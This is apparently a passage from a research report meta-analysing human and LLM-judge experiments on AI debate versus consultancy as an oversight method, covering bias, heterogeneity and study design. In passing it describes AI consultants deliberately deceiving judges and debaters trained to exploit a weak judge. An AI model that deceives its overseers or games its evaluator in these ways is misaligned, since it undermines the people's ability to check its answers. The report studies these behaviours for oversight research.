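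Newer models could shift the effect either way. A model that lies more convincingly would make a 50/50 consultant more dangerous, so debate would look better by comparison. But the same model might defend a wrong answer in debate with arguments that its opponent can't refute in three short turns. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* (Carro et al.) cites a 2026 experiment that trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

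Michael et al. and Kenton et al. both suggest that honesty training may have made their models worse at defending wrong answers. If so, a developer could change the measured effect of debate just by making a model more or less willing to argue for wrong answers.

One way to allow for all this is to widen the prediction as debaters differ more from the ones tested. With τ at 0.3, the standard deviation for the effect in a new setting was 0.35. If we assume the effect also drifts up or down by 0.2 in a typical year, the standard deviation rises to 0.40 after one year and 0.49 after three.

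### Hidden text and the number of rounds

None of the human experiments covered here compared debate with consultancy both with and without a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues made both comparisons in 2024 with LLM judges, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters.

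Debate beat consultancy whether or not the task had a hidden article to quote from. Hidden text mattered more for the comparison with unaided judgment. Debate beat unaided judgment for every judge except the weakest when there was an article, but the results were mixed when there wasn't. If people respond similarly, hidden text explains much of the 28-point gain over unaided judgment in Khan and colleagues' experiments, but less of the 10-point gain over consultancy.

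The number of rounds hardly varied between the human studies, so it can't explain much of the difference in their effects. Three of the four larger studies used three rounds, and Michael and colleagues' human debates averaged 2.7. Six of the 24 wrong judgments in those debates came after a single round, but judges chose when to stop, so we can't conclude from these cases that another round would have helped.

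Experiments with LLM judges did vary the number of rounds and found little effect. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant difference between one round and three. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed the rebuttals from their debates. Judges gave the same verdict with or without them 94% to 99% of the time in the model pairings where debate helped.

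### Judges' prior beliefs

Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and by 4.7 points among sceptical judges. Only the first difference is significant. (A figure caption gives p < 0.01 for the sceptics, but the text gives 0.2, and the counts rule out the smaller value.) Concluding that debate works for one group and not the other requires a test of the difference between the two effects, not just a separate test of each.

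The table gives the counts for both groups and for a similar division in Carro and colleagues' experiment, which asked people before the session what they generally believed about each technology.

| Judges | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy | Difference in points | Log odds ratio (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | 165/232 | 127/227 | 15.2 | 0.66 (0.20) |
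| COVID-19, sceptical | 149/216 | 142/221 | 4.7 | 0.21 (0.20) |
| Technology, right general belief | 33/47 | 28/48 | 11.9 | 0.52 (0.43) |
| Technology, wrong general belief | 20/45 | 11/32 | 10.1 | 0.42 (0.48) |

For COVID-19, the two log odds ratios differ by 0.45, with a standard error of 0.28 and a p-value of 0.11. Rahman and colleagues ran a similar test that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person. They estimated that debate's odds ratio is 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13).

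That result gives a Bayes factor of only about 1.2 for a difference, whether the prior standard deviation is 0.25 or 0.5. The probability of a difference in the reported direction is still 83% under the narrower prior and 90% under the wider one.

In Carro and colleagues' study, debate's advantage was about the same for people with right and wrong general beliefs, which doesn't strengthen the case. But the groups were so small that the study could have missed a large difference. Combining the two studies gives a difference of 0.38 in log odds ratios, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.90.

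If the COVID-19 difference is real, it probably comes more from consultancy than from debate. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. After consultancy, accuracy fell by about seven points among mainstream judges and rose by five among sceptics. It would therefore be misleading to claim that debate suits people with mainstream views, even if the subgroup result held up.

Judges' initial confidence may matter more than what they believe. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate's lead over consultancy was 20 points among judges who started with low confidence, 10 points among those with moderate confidence and 7 among those with high confidence. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident people improved more after debate, by about four points, but none of their tests was significant. Low initial confidence might help explain the large effect in Khan and colleagues'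 experiment, where the judges knew nothing about the story.

### What 106 human-AI experiments found

Research on human-AI collaboration has far more studies to compare. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

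The effect of combining people with AI depended on the type of task and, more strongly, on whether the people or the AI were better at it. The combination showed a loss of 0.27 standard deviations on tasks that required a choice between fixed options and a gain of 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something. It beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

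One set of experiments in the review used the same interface and an AI that was always 73% accurate. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

A debate judge chooses between fixed options and usually knows less than the AI. On tasks like this, people with AI help tended to do worse than the AI alone. This finding supports the earlier doubts about beating open consultancy, but it does not show whether two advisers are better than one.

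Such findings may also be unstable. In their review, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of giving people explanations along with the AI's answer. But in the October 2026 run of *AutoAnalysis*, by the same researchers, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the studies in the 2024 review, suggests that explanations help mainly when people also find out whether they were right. In the debate experiments, Michael and colleagues' judges learned the correct answer after every session, but Carro and colleagues' participants judged only one session, so they could not learn from feedback. A meta-regression could confuse the effect of this difference, too, with the effect of hidden text.

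### How LLM judges respond to debate

LLM judges are cheap enough to solve the problem of small samples. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. But models and people may respond differently to the same debate.

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, since their strongest debater and judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro. More recent work offers a better idea of when debate helps a model. In the five pairings of debater and judge that Elasky and colleagues' paper reports, one model proposes an answer and a critic says whether it agrees. The comparison is with open consultancy. Debate improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made almost no difference in the other two. (The score averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.)

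Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. *When does debate help a weak judge* gives one example where debate helped and one where it didn't. In the first, a program was supposed to build a tree with a given total size, and the critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes can't have a total below five. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program. In the second, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that the code did not contain.

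This explanation is a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues say, because it rests on only five pairings. It fits the human results fairly well, because debaters who have read the story are much better than the judge at telling which answer is right. But nobody has tested it on people, and the baseline differs from the one in the pooled human studies.

Carro and colleagues gave the same kinds of debate to people and models. People became more accurate, while the models' results varied. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, three other commercial models showed no significant change, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

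Part of the reason is that most of the commercial models could already answer correctly and had little room to improve. The researchers therefore also instructed models to hold a right or wrong general belief. With these instructions, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Sonnet 4's answers moved further towards its assigned belief, and its accuracy with a wrong belief fell from 13% to 8%. The accuracy of people with a wrong belief rose from 20% to 44%.

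In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o without a persona was right after 69.8% of debates, almost the same as the human judges' 70.1%. But the model and the human judge gave the same verdict on only 67.9% of debates, and two judges with those accuracies would agree 58% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. After consultancy, they agreed only 52.2% of the time. Giving the model personas based on the human participants' demographic details and beliefs raised its accuracy after debate to between 77% and 79%, further from the human judges' accuracy.

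### Borrowing with a discount

A Bayesian analysis can use LLM results without treating them as human data. Researchers face a similar problem when they borrow results from earlier patients for a drug trial. The US drug regulator's draft guidance discusses power priors and mixture priors for such borrowing, according to Xtalks' *FDA Draft Guidance Sets Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*.

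A **power prior** raises the likelihood of the borrowed data to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood of human data × (likelihood of LLM data)<sup>*a*</sup>

If *a* is 0.01, 10,000 LLM judgments count as 100. With normal approximations, this multiplies the weight of the LLM result by *a*.

Suppose a human study finds a log odds ratio of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.30, while a large LLM study finds zero with a standard error of 0.05. Their weights are 11.1 and 400. With a flat prior and no discount, the combined estimate is 0.40 × 11.1/411.1 = 0.01, so the human data barely affect it. If *a* is 0.01, the LLM weight falls to 4 and the estimate rises to 0.40 × 11.1/15.1 = 0.29.

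The analyst has to choose *a*, and the discount stays the same however much the two sources conflict. A **robust mixture prior** adjusts to the conflict. It combines a narrow prior based on the borrowed data with a wide prior that ignores them. Each starts with a set weight, and the human data then shift weight towards whichever prior predicted them better.

In the same example, suppose the narrow prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the wide prior has a standard deviation of 0.5, and each starts with a weight of 50%. The two priors predict the human result about equally well, so the weights hardly change, and the estimate is 0.15. If the human study had a standard error of 0.10 instead, the narrow prior's weight would drop to 1% and the estimate would be 0.38.

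Mixture priors therefore give little protection when the human study is small, which is when researchers are most tempted to borrow from LLM data. The starting weight has to reflect doubts about that data. Cytel's *FDA's Bayesian Guidance*, written for companies that run trials, recommends choosing the discounting method before seeing the results.

### How large the discount should be

The right discount depends on how far LLM effects tend to be from human effects in the same experiment. If the gap has a standard deviation of σ, an LLM result with standard error *s* predicts the human effect with a variance of *s*² + σ². This is equivalent to a power prior with

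*a* = *s*²/(*s*² + σ²)

Two of the human experiments also tested LLM judges against a 50/50 consultant and reported enough data to calculate the gap between LLM and human results. In Carro and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 with instructed beliefs had a log odds ratio of 0.11, compared with 0.36 for people. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had a log odds ratio of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for people. The gaps, LLM minus human, are −0.25 and 0.37. Sampling error could account for both, but two gaps can't rule out a much larger σ. Setting σ to 0.3 seems reasonable and perhaps generous, and 0.5 would be more cautious.

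If σ is 0.3, *a* should be about 0.03 for an LLM study with a standard error of 0.05. It should get smaller as the LLM study grows, because more LLM judgments don't reduce the gap between models and people. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the draft guidance measures a prior's influence as an effective sample size. By that measure, assuming accuracies of 80% and 70%, an unlimited number of LLM judgments would be worth about 120 human judgments in each arm of the same experiment if σ is 0.3, and about 45 if σ is 0.5.

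LLM results are worth even less for estimating the average effect across studies, because results from one set-up also typically differ from that average by about τ. With σ and τ both at 0.3, adding an LLM result with no sampling error would reduce the standard error of the pooled human average only from 0.18 to 0.16. It would also change the average from 0.41 to 0.37 if the LLM judge were Claude Sonnet 4, or to 0.47 if it were Qwen2.5-7B. The main human estimate should leave out the LLM results, because the small gain in precision doesn't justify making the estimate depend on which model the analyst picked.

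## Selective reporting, shared materials and other errors that pooling does not remove

Pooling reduces random error because the random errors in different studies tend to cancel out, but it does not remove a bias that pushes every study in the same direction. If all six comparisons in the pool overstated the log odds ratio by 0.2, the average would be 0.2 too high. With sixty such comparisons, the average would still be 0.2 too high, but the interval around it would be narrower.

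Pooling more studies reduces the uncertainty from unrelated biases much more than the uncertainty from a shared bias. With τ at 0.3, the average effect is 0.41 with a standard error of 0.18. Allowing for a bias in either direction, with a standard deviation of 0.2, raises the standard error to 0.20 if the studies' biases are unrelated and to 0.27 if all the studies share one bias. Ten times as many similar studies would reduce the standard error to 0.06 in the first case but only to 0.21 in the second. The figures in this section are this report's own calculations unless a sentence credits a study. They use a flat prior on the average effect and keep τ at 0.3 except where stated.

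### Results that nobody reports

Publication bias arises when researchers or journals are more likely to report a significant result than a non-significant one. A selection model tries to undo this by including the chance of being reported in the likelihood. In the simplest version, every result that significantly favours debate gets reported, and any other result has a smaller relative chance, ω. The likelihood of a reported result *d* is then

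*f*(*d*) × *w*(*d*) / [*P* + ω(1 − *P*)]

Here *f*(*d*) is the normal curve from the pooling model, *w*(*d*) is 1 for a significant result and ω for any other, and *P* is the probability that a study of that size would reach significance. The denominator matters most because a small study rarely reaches significance unless the effect is large. A significant small study therefore counts for less once the model allows for unreported nonsignificant results.

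| Relative chance of reporting a non-significant result (ω) | Average effect | Accuracy after debate, if 70% after consultancy | Probability that the average is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.41 | 78% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.32 | 76% | 97% |
| 20% | 0.19 | 74% | 87% |

Strong selection would therefore halve the estimated gain, but we can't tell from the data how strong the selection was. Three of the six comparisons significantly favour debate, when about two would be expected to without selection, and the six results are only 2.3 times as probable with ω at 20% as with ω at 100%.

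Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, developed by Maier, Bartoš and Wagenmakers, avoids choosing one value of ω by adding models with publication bias to the model averaging used earlier. A much simplified version gives the three values of ω in the table equal prior probability. Their posterior probabilities are 20%, 34% and 46%, from the top row to the bottom, and the averaged effect is 0.28. With six results, this average depends heavily on which values of ω are included.

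The model also does not match how these results came to be reported. Michael and colleagues published their null result with AI debaters in the same paper as their significant result with human debaters, so the null result was not selected for publication on its own. The row from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is not significant either, but the paper's main test, which compares people's answers with their own earlier ones, is significant. Strong selection also fits poorly with the fact that Parrish and colleagues twice put a null result in a paper's title. Recchia and colleagues preregistered both of their studies and published the null results, along with a list of departures from their plan.

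Another common check looks for small studies with unusually large effects, which selective reporting tends to leave in the literature. Here the pattern is reversed, with the small comparisons less favourable to debate than the large ones. Adjusting for this with a simple regression of effect on standard error would raise the fixed-effect average from 0.49 to 1.0. That estimate is not credible, because the regression fits a line through six comparisons that differ in much more than size.

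It is probably more useful to ask how many unseen studies would change the conclusion. Halving the average would take about eight abandoned experiments, each as large as Michael and colleagues' AI sessions (163 judgments) and each finding no difference. Experiments of that size take months, and eight missing ones seem unlikely in such a small field. Abandoned pilots are much more plausible, but halving the average would take about 46 null results, each the size of the two New York University pilots combined.

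### Do the New York University pilots belong in the pool?

Those pilots are the only known case of a dropped debate experiment with human judges that left a public record. A forum post, *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, reported them, and its author does not count them as a negative result for debate.

The argument is that the experiment never created the problem debate is supposed to solve. The researchers wanted judges without programming experience to face models that could exploit their ignorance. That required dishonest consultants to fool judges fairly often, and they didn't. GPT-4-Turbo made vague arguments that ignored the code. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for the wrong answer if the prompt contained any hint of misleading someone, and it sometimes switched sides on easy questions. In the second pilot, judges gave the right answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant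 was lying and only 66% when the consultant was honest.

This argument is reasonable, and the researchers did not invent it only after seeing all the results, since they responded to high accuracy in consultancy in the first pilot by choosing harder questions. But the only written statement of the criterion is in a post that also reports the results, and it gives no threshold for how often a consultant must succeed.

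Excluding studies because judges were too accurate after consultancy is risky, since that same accuracy is compared with accuracy after debate. Suppose judges' true accuracy is 80% under both protocols, each experiment has ten judgments per arm, and researchers discard any experiment in which judges get more than eight consultancies right. In the remaining experiments, average accuracy is 72% after consultancy and 80% after debate, so the rule creates a false eight-point advantage for debate. With 100 judgments per arm and the same 80% cutoff, the false advantage is about three points.

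A rule that excluded the pilots would, if applied consistently, also exclude Michael and colleagues' AI sessions. Judges in their AI consultancies were right 80% of the time and, as in the pilots, did better against dishonest consultants than honest ones. Dropping only the pilots raises the pooled average from 0.41 to 0.46. Dropping the AI sessions as well raises it to 0.55, a gain of ten points from 70%, compared with eight for the full pool. The pilots and the AI sessions are the only two comparisons in the pool that favour consultancy, so excluding both would leave only results that favour debate.

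The pilots should stay in the main analysis, where they have 2% of the weight and do little harm. A second analysis that applies the same rule to every study can address the separate question of how debate performs against competent liars. Future experiments could fix the pass mark in advance and first test the consultants on a separate group of judges, so that the liars' success is measured on different data from the comparison.

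### The same stories, judges and researchers

Three of the six comparisons use questions from the QuALITY reading test. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both took science-fiction stories from the same public archive, kept questions from the hard subset, and paired the right answer with the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting. Some questions may be identical, which the researchers could check from their records.

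The studies also share people. The five judges in the coding pilots had already worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. Julian Michael led the first hidden-story study with human debaters, collaborated on the pilots and is an author of Rahman and colleagues' paper, and Khan and colleagues thank him for technical advice. Samuel Bowman is an author of both hidden-story papers in the pool and collaborated on the pilots. This overlap means that later experiments inherited design choices from earlier ones. For example, Khan and colleagues say they followed Michael and colleagues' version of consultancy, as do Rahman and colleagues. The overlap is not evidence of partiality, since Bowman is also an author of both null papers by Parrish and colleagues.

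One inherited choice is the software that marks genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues say their results are limited to set-ups where debaters can supply verified evidence, because the dishonest debater could otherwise make up a different story. When they removed quotations from sessions judged by language models, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy. If genuine quotations help debate more than consultancy, all three comparisons overstate the advantage debate would have without verified quotations, and averaging the comparisons does not reveal this bias.

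The usual statistical response is the three-level model, here with a level for groups of related studies instead of results from one paper:

θ<sub>*i*</sub> = μ + γ<sub>*g*</sub> + δ<sub>*i*</sub>

The true effect in study *i* is now the sum of the overall average, a deviation γ that all studies in its group *g* share, and the study's own deviation δ. So three studies in one group no longer count as three independent tests of how debate works in general.

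Suppose the hidden-story comparisons form one group and every other comparison is its own group. If half of the variance between studies is shared within groups, the average stays at 0.41 and its 95% interval widens from 0.07–0.76 to 0.02–0.79. If all of it is shared, the interval is 0.01 to 0.83. Grouping by researchers widens the interval more, because everything except the October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues then falls into one group. With half the variance shared, the interval is −0.01 to 0.88.

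The shares are assumptions in all three cases, because four groups, or two, are far too few to estimate how much groups differ. The extra level also treats the shared deviations as centred on zero. It widens the interval if hidden stories are unusual, but it can't correct for a feature that makes debate look better in every group.

### Comparisons without full randomization

Michael and colleagues added consultancy and AI debaters partway through data collection, while the mix of participants was changing. To check whether this mattered, they fitted a logistic model in which each judge has a general level of skill and a separate adjustment for each kind of session. After adjusting for differences between judges, human consultancy was 0.7 below human debate on the log odds scale (p = 0.0487), compared with 0.65 in the raw counts. Judges' correctness also varied about as much within a single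 story or question as across the whole dataset, so the choice of story does not seem to have decided many outcomes.

The same model's results are less favorable to debate in the AI sessions. It estimated AI consultancy as level with human debate and AI debate as 0.5 below it. This puts AI debate at a disadvantage of about 0.5 relative to AI consultancy, compared with 0.13 in the raw counts. This estimate is shaky because the model also found very large differences between judges in AI consultancy. Replacing both raw effects with the adjusted ones, while keeping the original standard errors, lowers the pooled average from 0.41 to 0.37.

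These checks adjust for differences between judges but not for changes over time. The participants held regular feedback meetings about debates that had gone wrong. They were already experienced with human debates when these meetings began, and most of the discussion was about consultancies and AI sessions. Judges learned to ask for longer quotations and to confront the consultant with the opposing account, which would make consultancy look better than it would with untrained judges. But dishonest consultants also got advice, such as to seem cooperative and to deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer. It is hard to say whether judges or dishonest consultants gained more. Restricting the comparison to the months when both protocols were running would be a better test than another adjustment for judges.

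When the likely direction of a bias is clearer, the analyst can use a **bias-adjustment prior**. The analyst states how large the bias probably is and how uncertain that guess is, subtracts the expected bias from the study's result, and adds the uncertainty to the result's variance. The study by Rahman and colleagues is the obvious candidate, because they chose their debate judges partly for careful reasoning in earlier consultancies. If this selection inflated debate's log odds ratio by 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the study's adjusted effect is 0.24 and the pooled average falls from 0.41 to 0.37. The 0.2 is a guess, but writing it down lets a critic try another number and see how the pooled average changes.

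Rahman and colleagues also filtered completed sessions for quality, leaving 448 in each arm. A filter can create a difference if it removes wrong answers more often from one arm than from the other. But to explain the whole ten-point gap, it would have had to discard about 75 wrong debate judgments, no correct ones and no consultancy sessions. That is hard to believe, though a much milder imbalance could account for a point or two.

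### Right answers without oversight

Even when a gain in accuracy is unbiased, researchers can misread its cause. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. The paper suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts for MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, they found that people who ended with the right answer had taken an average of 4.5 turns with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with the wrong one. People who asked the model nothing did best. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

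Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This strategy can outscore both the person and the model, even if the person checks none of the model's claims. Suppose a person knows the answer to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the others, scoring 70%, while the model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest, they will score 40% + 0.6 × 75% = 85%. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the combined score is 97%, and the lead over the model shrinks from ten points to two.

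The turn counts don't prove that this happened. People probably ask more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong, which would produce the same correlation. The explanation also doesn't apply to Bowman and colleagues' other task, drawn from QuALITY. Participants in that task had five minutes with a long story, and the number of turns was unrelated to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues accept that the strategy would not have worked there.

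Their second study gives another reason not to infer from accuracy that people are overseeing the AI. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer averaged 73%, about the same as the participants who saw GPT-4's answers. But their individual scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. The participants who saw GPT-4's answers clustered near its own accuracy of 75%, as they would if they mostly deferred to it.

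Judges' prior knowledge is mostly not a problem in the debate pool, because the questions are about stories hidden from the judges. It is a more serious problem for COVID-19 claims. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate judges were right 63.2% of the time before the debate started, and consultancy judges were right 60.0% of the time at the end. A debate that left every first answer unchanged would therefore still have beaten consultancy by about three percentage points, out of debate's total lead of ten. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge abandoned that answer in about half of the sessions.

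The pooled average may be accurate and still not measure oversight, and no correction to the average can fix that. Estimating debate's effect separately for judges who began with the right answer and judges who began with the wrong one shows only which group gains. Finding out whether judges evaluated the arguments requires a different experiment, such as one that varies the quality of the arguments while keeping the answers the same.

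### Leaving studies out

Leave-one-out analysis repeats the pooling once for each study, with that study left out. It doesn't require a theory of what went wrong, so it is a good check on a study that a reader distrusts for any reason. The table gives the average log odds ratio and its 95% interval.

| Left out | Average if τ = 0 | Average if τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) | 0.41 (0.07 to 0.76) |
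| Michael and colleagues, human sessions | 0.47 (0.25 to 0.70) | 0.37 (−0.01 to 0.75) |
| Michael and colleagues, AI sessions | 0.55 (0.33 to 0.76) | 0.50 (0.12 to 0.87) |
| Khan and colleagues | 0.37 (0.10 to 0.63) | 0.31 (−0.10 to 0.71) |
| New York University pilots | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.72) | 0.46 (0.11 to 0.81) |
| Rahman and colleagues | 0.52 (0.26 to 0.77) | 0.40 (0.00 to 0.81) |
| Carro and colleagues | 0.51 (0.29 to 0.74) | 0.43 (0.04 to 0.81) |
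| All three hidden-story comparisons | 0.38 (0.07 to 0.70) | 0.31 (−0.21 to 0.84) |

The study by Rahman and colleagues would have 46% of the weight, more than any other, if every judgment counted as independent and τ were zero. With the correction for repeated judgments, removing the study hardly changes the average under either value of τ, because its result is close to the average of the others. But when τ is 0.3, the interval without it only just excludes zero.

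Khan and colleagues' experiment has more influence. When τ is 0.3, removing it lowers the probability that the average is positive from 99% to 93%. A pool should depend on its best study, so this drop does not suggest that the experiment is flawed.

Leaving out one study at a time cannot expose an error that several studies share, because the others stay in the pool. The last row therefore leaves out all the hidden-story comparisons, which leaves one study of COVID-19 claims, one of little-known technologies, and 40 judgments about computer code. When τ is 0.3, the average still has an 88% probability of being positive, but the interval includes a substantial harm.

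## How many more studies, and of what kind, would give a firm answer

New studies could make the pooled average more certain, but how much more depends heavily on whether they add judges or settings. Calculations in this section that are not credited to a study are this report's own and use τ = 0.3 unless stated otherwise.

### The precision formula

In the pooling model, one study's result has a variance of τ² + *s*² around the overall average, where *s* is the study's own standard error. Averaging *k* similar studies divides that by *k*:

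standard error of the average = √((τ² + *s*²)/*k*)

More judgments make *s* smaller but leave τ unchanged, so a single study with unlimited judges would still estimate the average effect with a standard error of 0.3. The six existing comparisons together already give a standard error of 0.18, though most of them are small.

Suppose each new study has a standard error of 0.3, which takes about 135 independent judgments per arm if judges are right 75% of the time after consultancy and 82% after debate. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 for the average would then take (0.09 + 0.09)/0.1² = 18 studies. It would still take nine studies if each had unlimited judges.

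The current average of 0.41 means a rise in accuracy from 75% to 82%, with a 95% interval of 76% to 87% for accuracy after debate. A standard error of 0.1 would narrow that interval to 79% to 85%. The existing comparisons provide about a third of the information needed, so if we trust them, about 12 more studies of this size would be enough.

The number depends heavily on the value of τ.

| τ | Studies needed with 135 judgments per arm | Studies needed with unlimited judges |
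|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 25 |

Eighteen studies would need about 4,850 judgments. At 11 minutes each, the average in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the judging would take about 890 hours, less than it took in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Finding 18 suitable tasks and people to build an experiment around each one would be harder.

*Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (Pawel, Consonni and Held, 2022) gives a formula for balancing these costs. The best number of judgments per study is (λ/τ) × √(cost of adding a study / cost of adding a judgment), where λ is a study's standard error with a single observation. For debate, λ is about 4.9. The best size is about 140 judgments per arm if setting up a study costs as much as collecting 300 judgments, and about 260 if it costs as much as collecting 1,000.

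### Forty-five experiments on one question

A large economics project shows how well the precision formula works. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked 45 teams to design their own experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments, about 400 to each. On average, competition worsened moral behaviour slightly, by 0.086 standard deviations.

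The standard deviation of the true effects between designs (τ) was 0.169, 57% larger than the typical sampling error. With these values, the formula gives a standard error of 0.030 for the average, the same as that implied by the published 95% interval of −0.144 to −0.027.

If all 18,123 people had taken part in one of those experiments, the standard error for the average effect would have been about 0.17, almost six times as large. The single experiment could also have found an effect in the wrong direction, because with this much variation competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of designs. The organisers could not have avoided this problem by choosing the best design, because the teams' ratings of one another's designs did not predict the results.

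### The same protocol or different ones

Running one protocol at several sites is easier than inventing a new experiment for each, and it makes the results more consistent. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, found a median τ of 0.06 standard deviations when researchers ran the same design on different populations, and 0.23 when they tested the same claim with different designs. Using a standard conversion, these are about 0.11 and 0.42 on the log odds scale. The 0.23 estimate comes from only two papers, so it is a rough guide.

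Other evidence also suggests that the same protocol gives similar results at different sites. *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) examined 68 effects from 13 multi-site projects and found no significant variation between sites in 71% of them. But on average the projects had only a 43% chance of detecting small variation. Larger effects also tended to vary more, so these projects, which included many near-zero effects, may understate how much results would vary between sites in debate studies.

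The next table compares four ways to use the same 4,850 judgments. It assumes that sites running the same protocol differ with a τ of 0.11 and that differences between protocols account for the rest of the 0.3.

| Plan | Standard error for one protocol | Standard error for the average across settings | The same, after adding the existing studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large study | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
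| One protocol at 18 sites | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Six protocols at three sites each | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 18 different protocols | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A shared protocol is best for settling a dispute about one result, such as whether debate between AI systems really gave no benefit in Michael and colleagues' experiment. Hedges argues in *The Statistics of Replication* that a single replication is almost never enough for this. In one example from Pawel and colleagues, a replication needs about 3,000 people at one site for an 80% chance of success, but only about half as many in total if it is split between two sites.

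Varying the protocol is much better for estimating the average effect of debate. The third plan in the table may be the best compromise. It is nearly as precise as the fourth, and repeating each protocol shows whether a surprising result came from the task or from the people who ran the study.

Deliberately varying the protocols would also help explain why effects differ. If nine of 18 studies hid a text from the judge and nine did not, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 in the log odds ratio. For the existing studies to have the same chance, the difference would have to be about 1.0. The organisers would have to ensure that the studies with hidden text did not differ systematically from the others in other ways.

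Estimating τ is harder than estimating the average. If 18 studies with 135 judgments per arm varied as much as expected, the 95% interval for τ would still run from about 0.1 to 0.6. Larger studies do help here, because they make real differences between studies easier to tell from sampling error. With four times as many judgments per arm, the interval would be about 0.2 to 0.5. *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (Bourazas, Consonni and Deldossi, 2023) provides a method for choosing sample sizes when variation between sites is the main question.

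### Reanalysing the records that already exist

Some questions can be answered without new judges, because Michael and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, Recchia and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues have published their data. Parrish and colleagues released the judgments from their single-turn experiment and most of the arguments.

With individual records, an analyst could fit the same model to every study, adjusting for judges and questions, instead of guessing at intraclass correlations. This would hardly improve the precision of the pooled average. Even if Rahman and colleagues' judgments were fully independent, the pooled standard error would fall by less than 0.01, because the reanalysis would add no new settings.

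The main benefit of reanalysing Rahman and colleagues' records would be to check for bias. If the records identify each judge, an analyst could compare the debate judges' results with the same judges' results in earlier consultancies. This would remove the effect of selecting better judges but not the effect of practice, which could be substantial. In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn experiment, accuracy rose by about four points between a worker's first ten tasks and last ten.

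Reanalysis can also change how researchers interpret a result. Recchia and colleagues could question the apparent success of the human-AI teams in Bowman and colleagues' study only because Bowman's group had shared its full transcripts.

### Agreeing on the analysis before the results

In a prospective meta-analysis, teams agree on the main outcome, the comparison and the analysis before anyone sees the results. They then pool every study regardless of its results, which prevents selective reporting within the project. Huber and colleagues' project worked this way. In a 2023 working-paper version of their article, Holzmeister and colleagues called for large projects of this kind that also vary the populations and the analyses.

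Planning the studies together also helps make their joint analysis sensitive enough. Hedges and Schauer (2021) point out in *The design of replication studies* that a set of replications has to be designed with this in mind. Studies planned separately may each be reasonable but still be too few, or too alike, to answer the question together.

A project on debate should randomly assign judges to protocols and run all the protocols over the same period, because earlier studies had problems with both. It should also include open consultancy, the baseline closest to ordinary use. This third arm would add about 135 judgments to each study, and 18 studies would then give a fairly precise answer for the comparison with open consultancy too. Collecting the data within a few months would keep changes in the debaters from being confused with differences between tasks. Huber and colleagues collected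 all of their data in one month.

### When to stop collecting judgments

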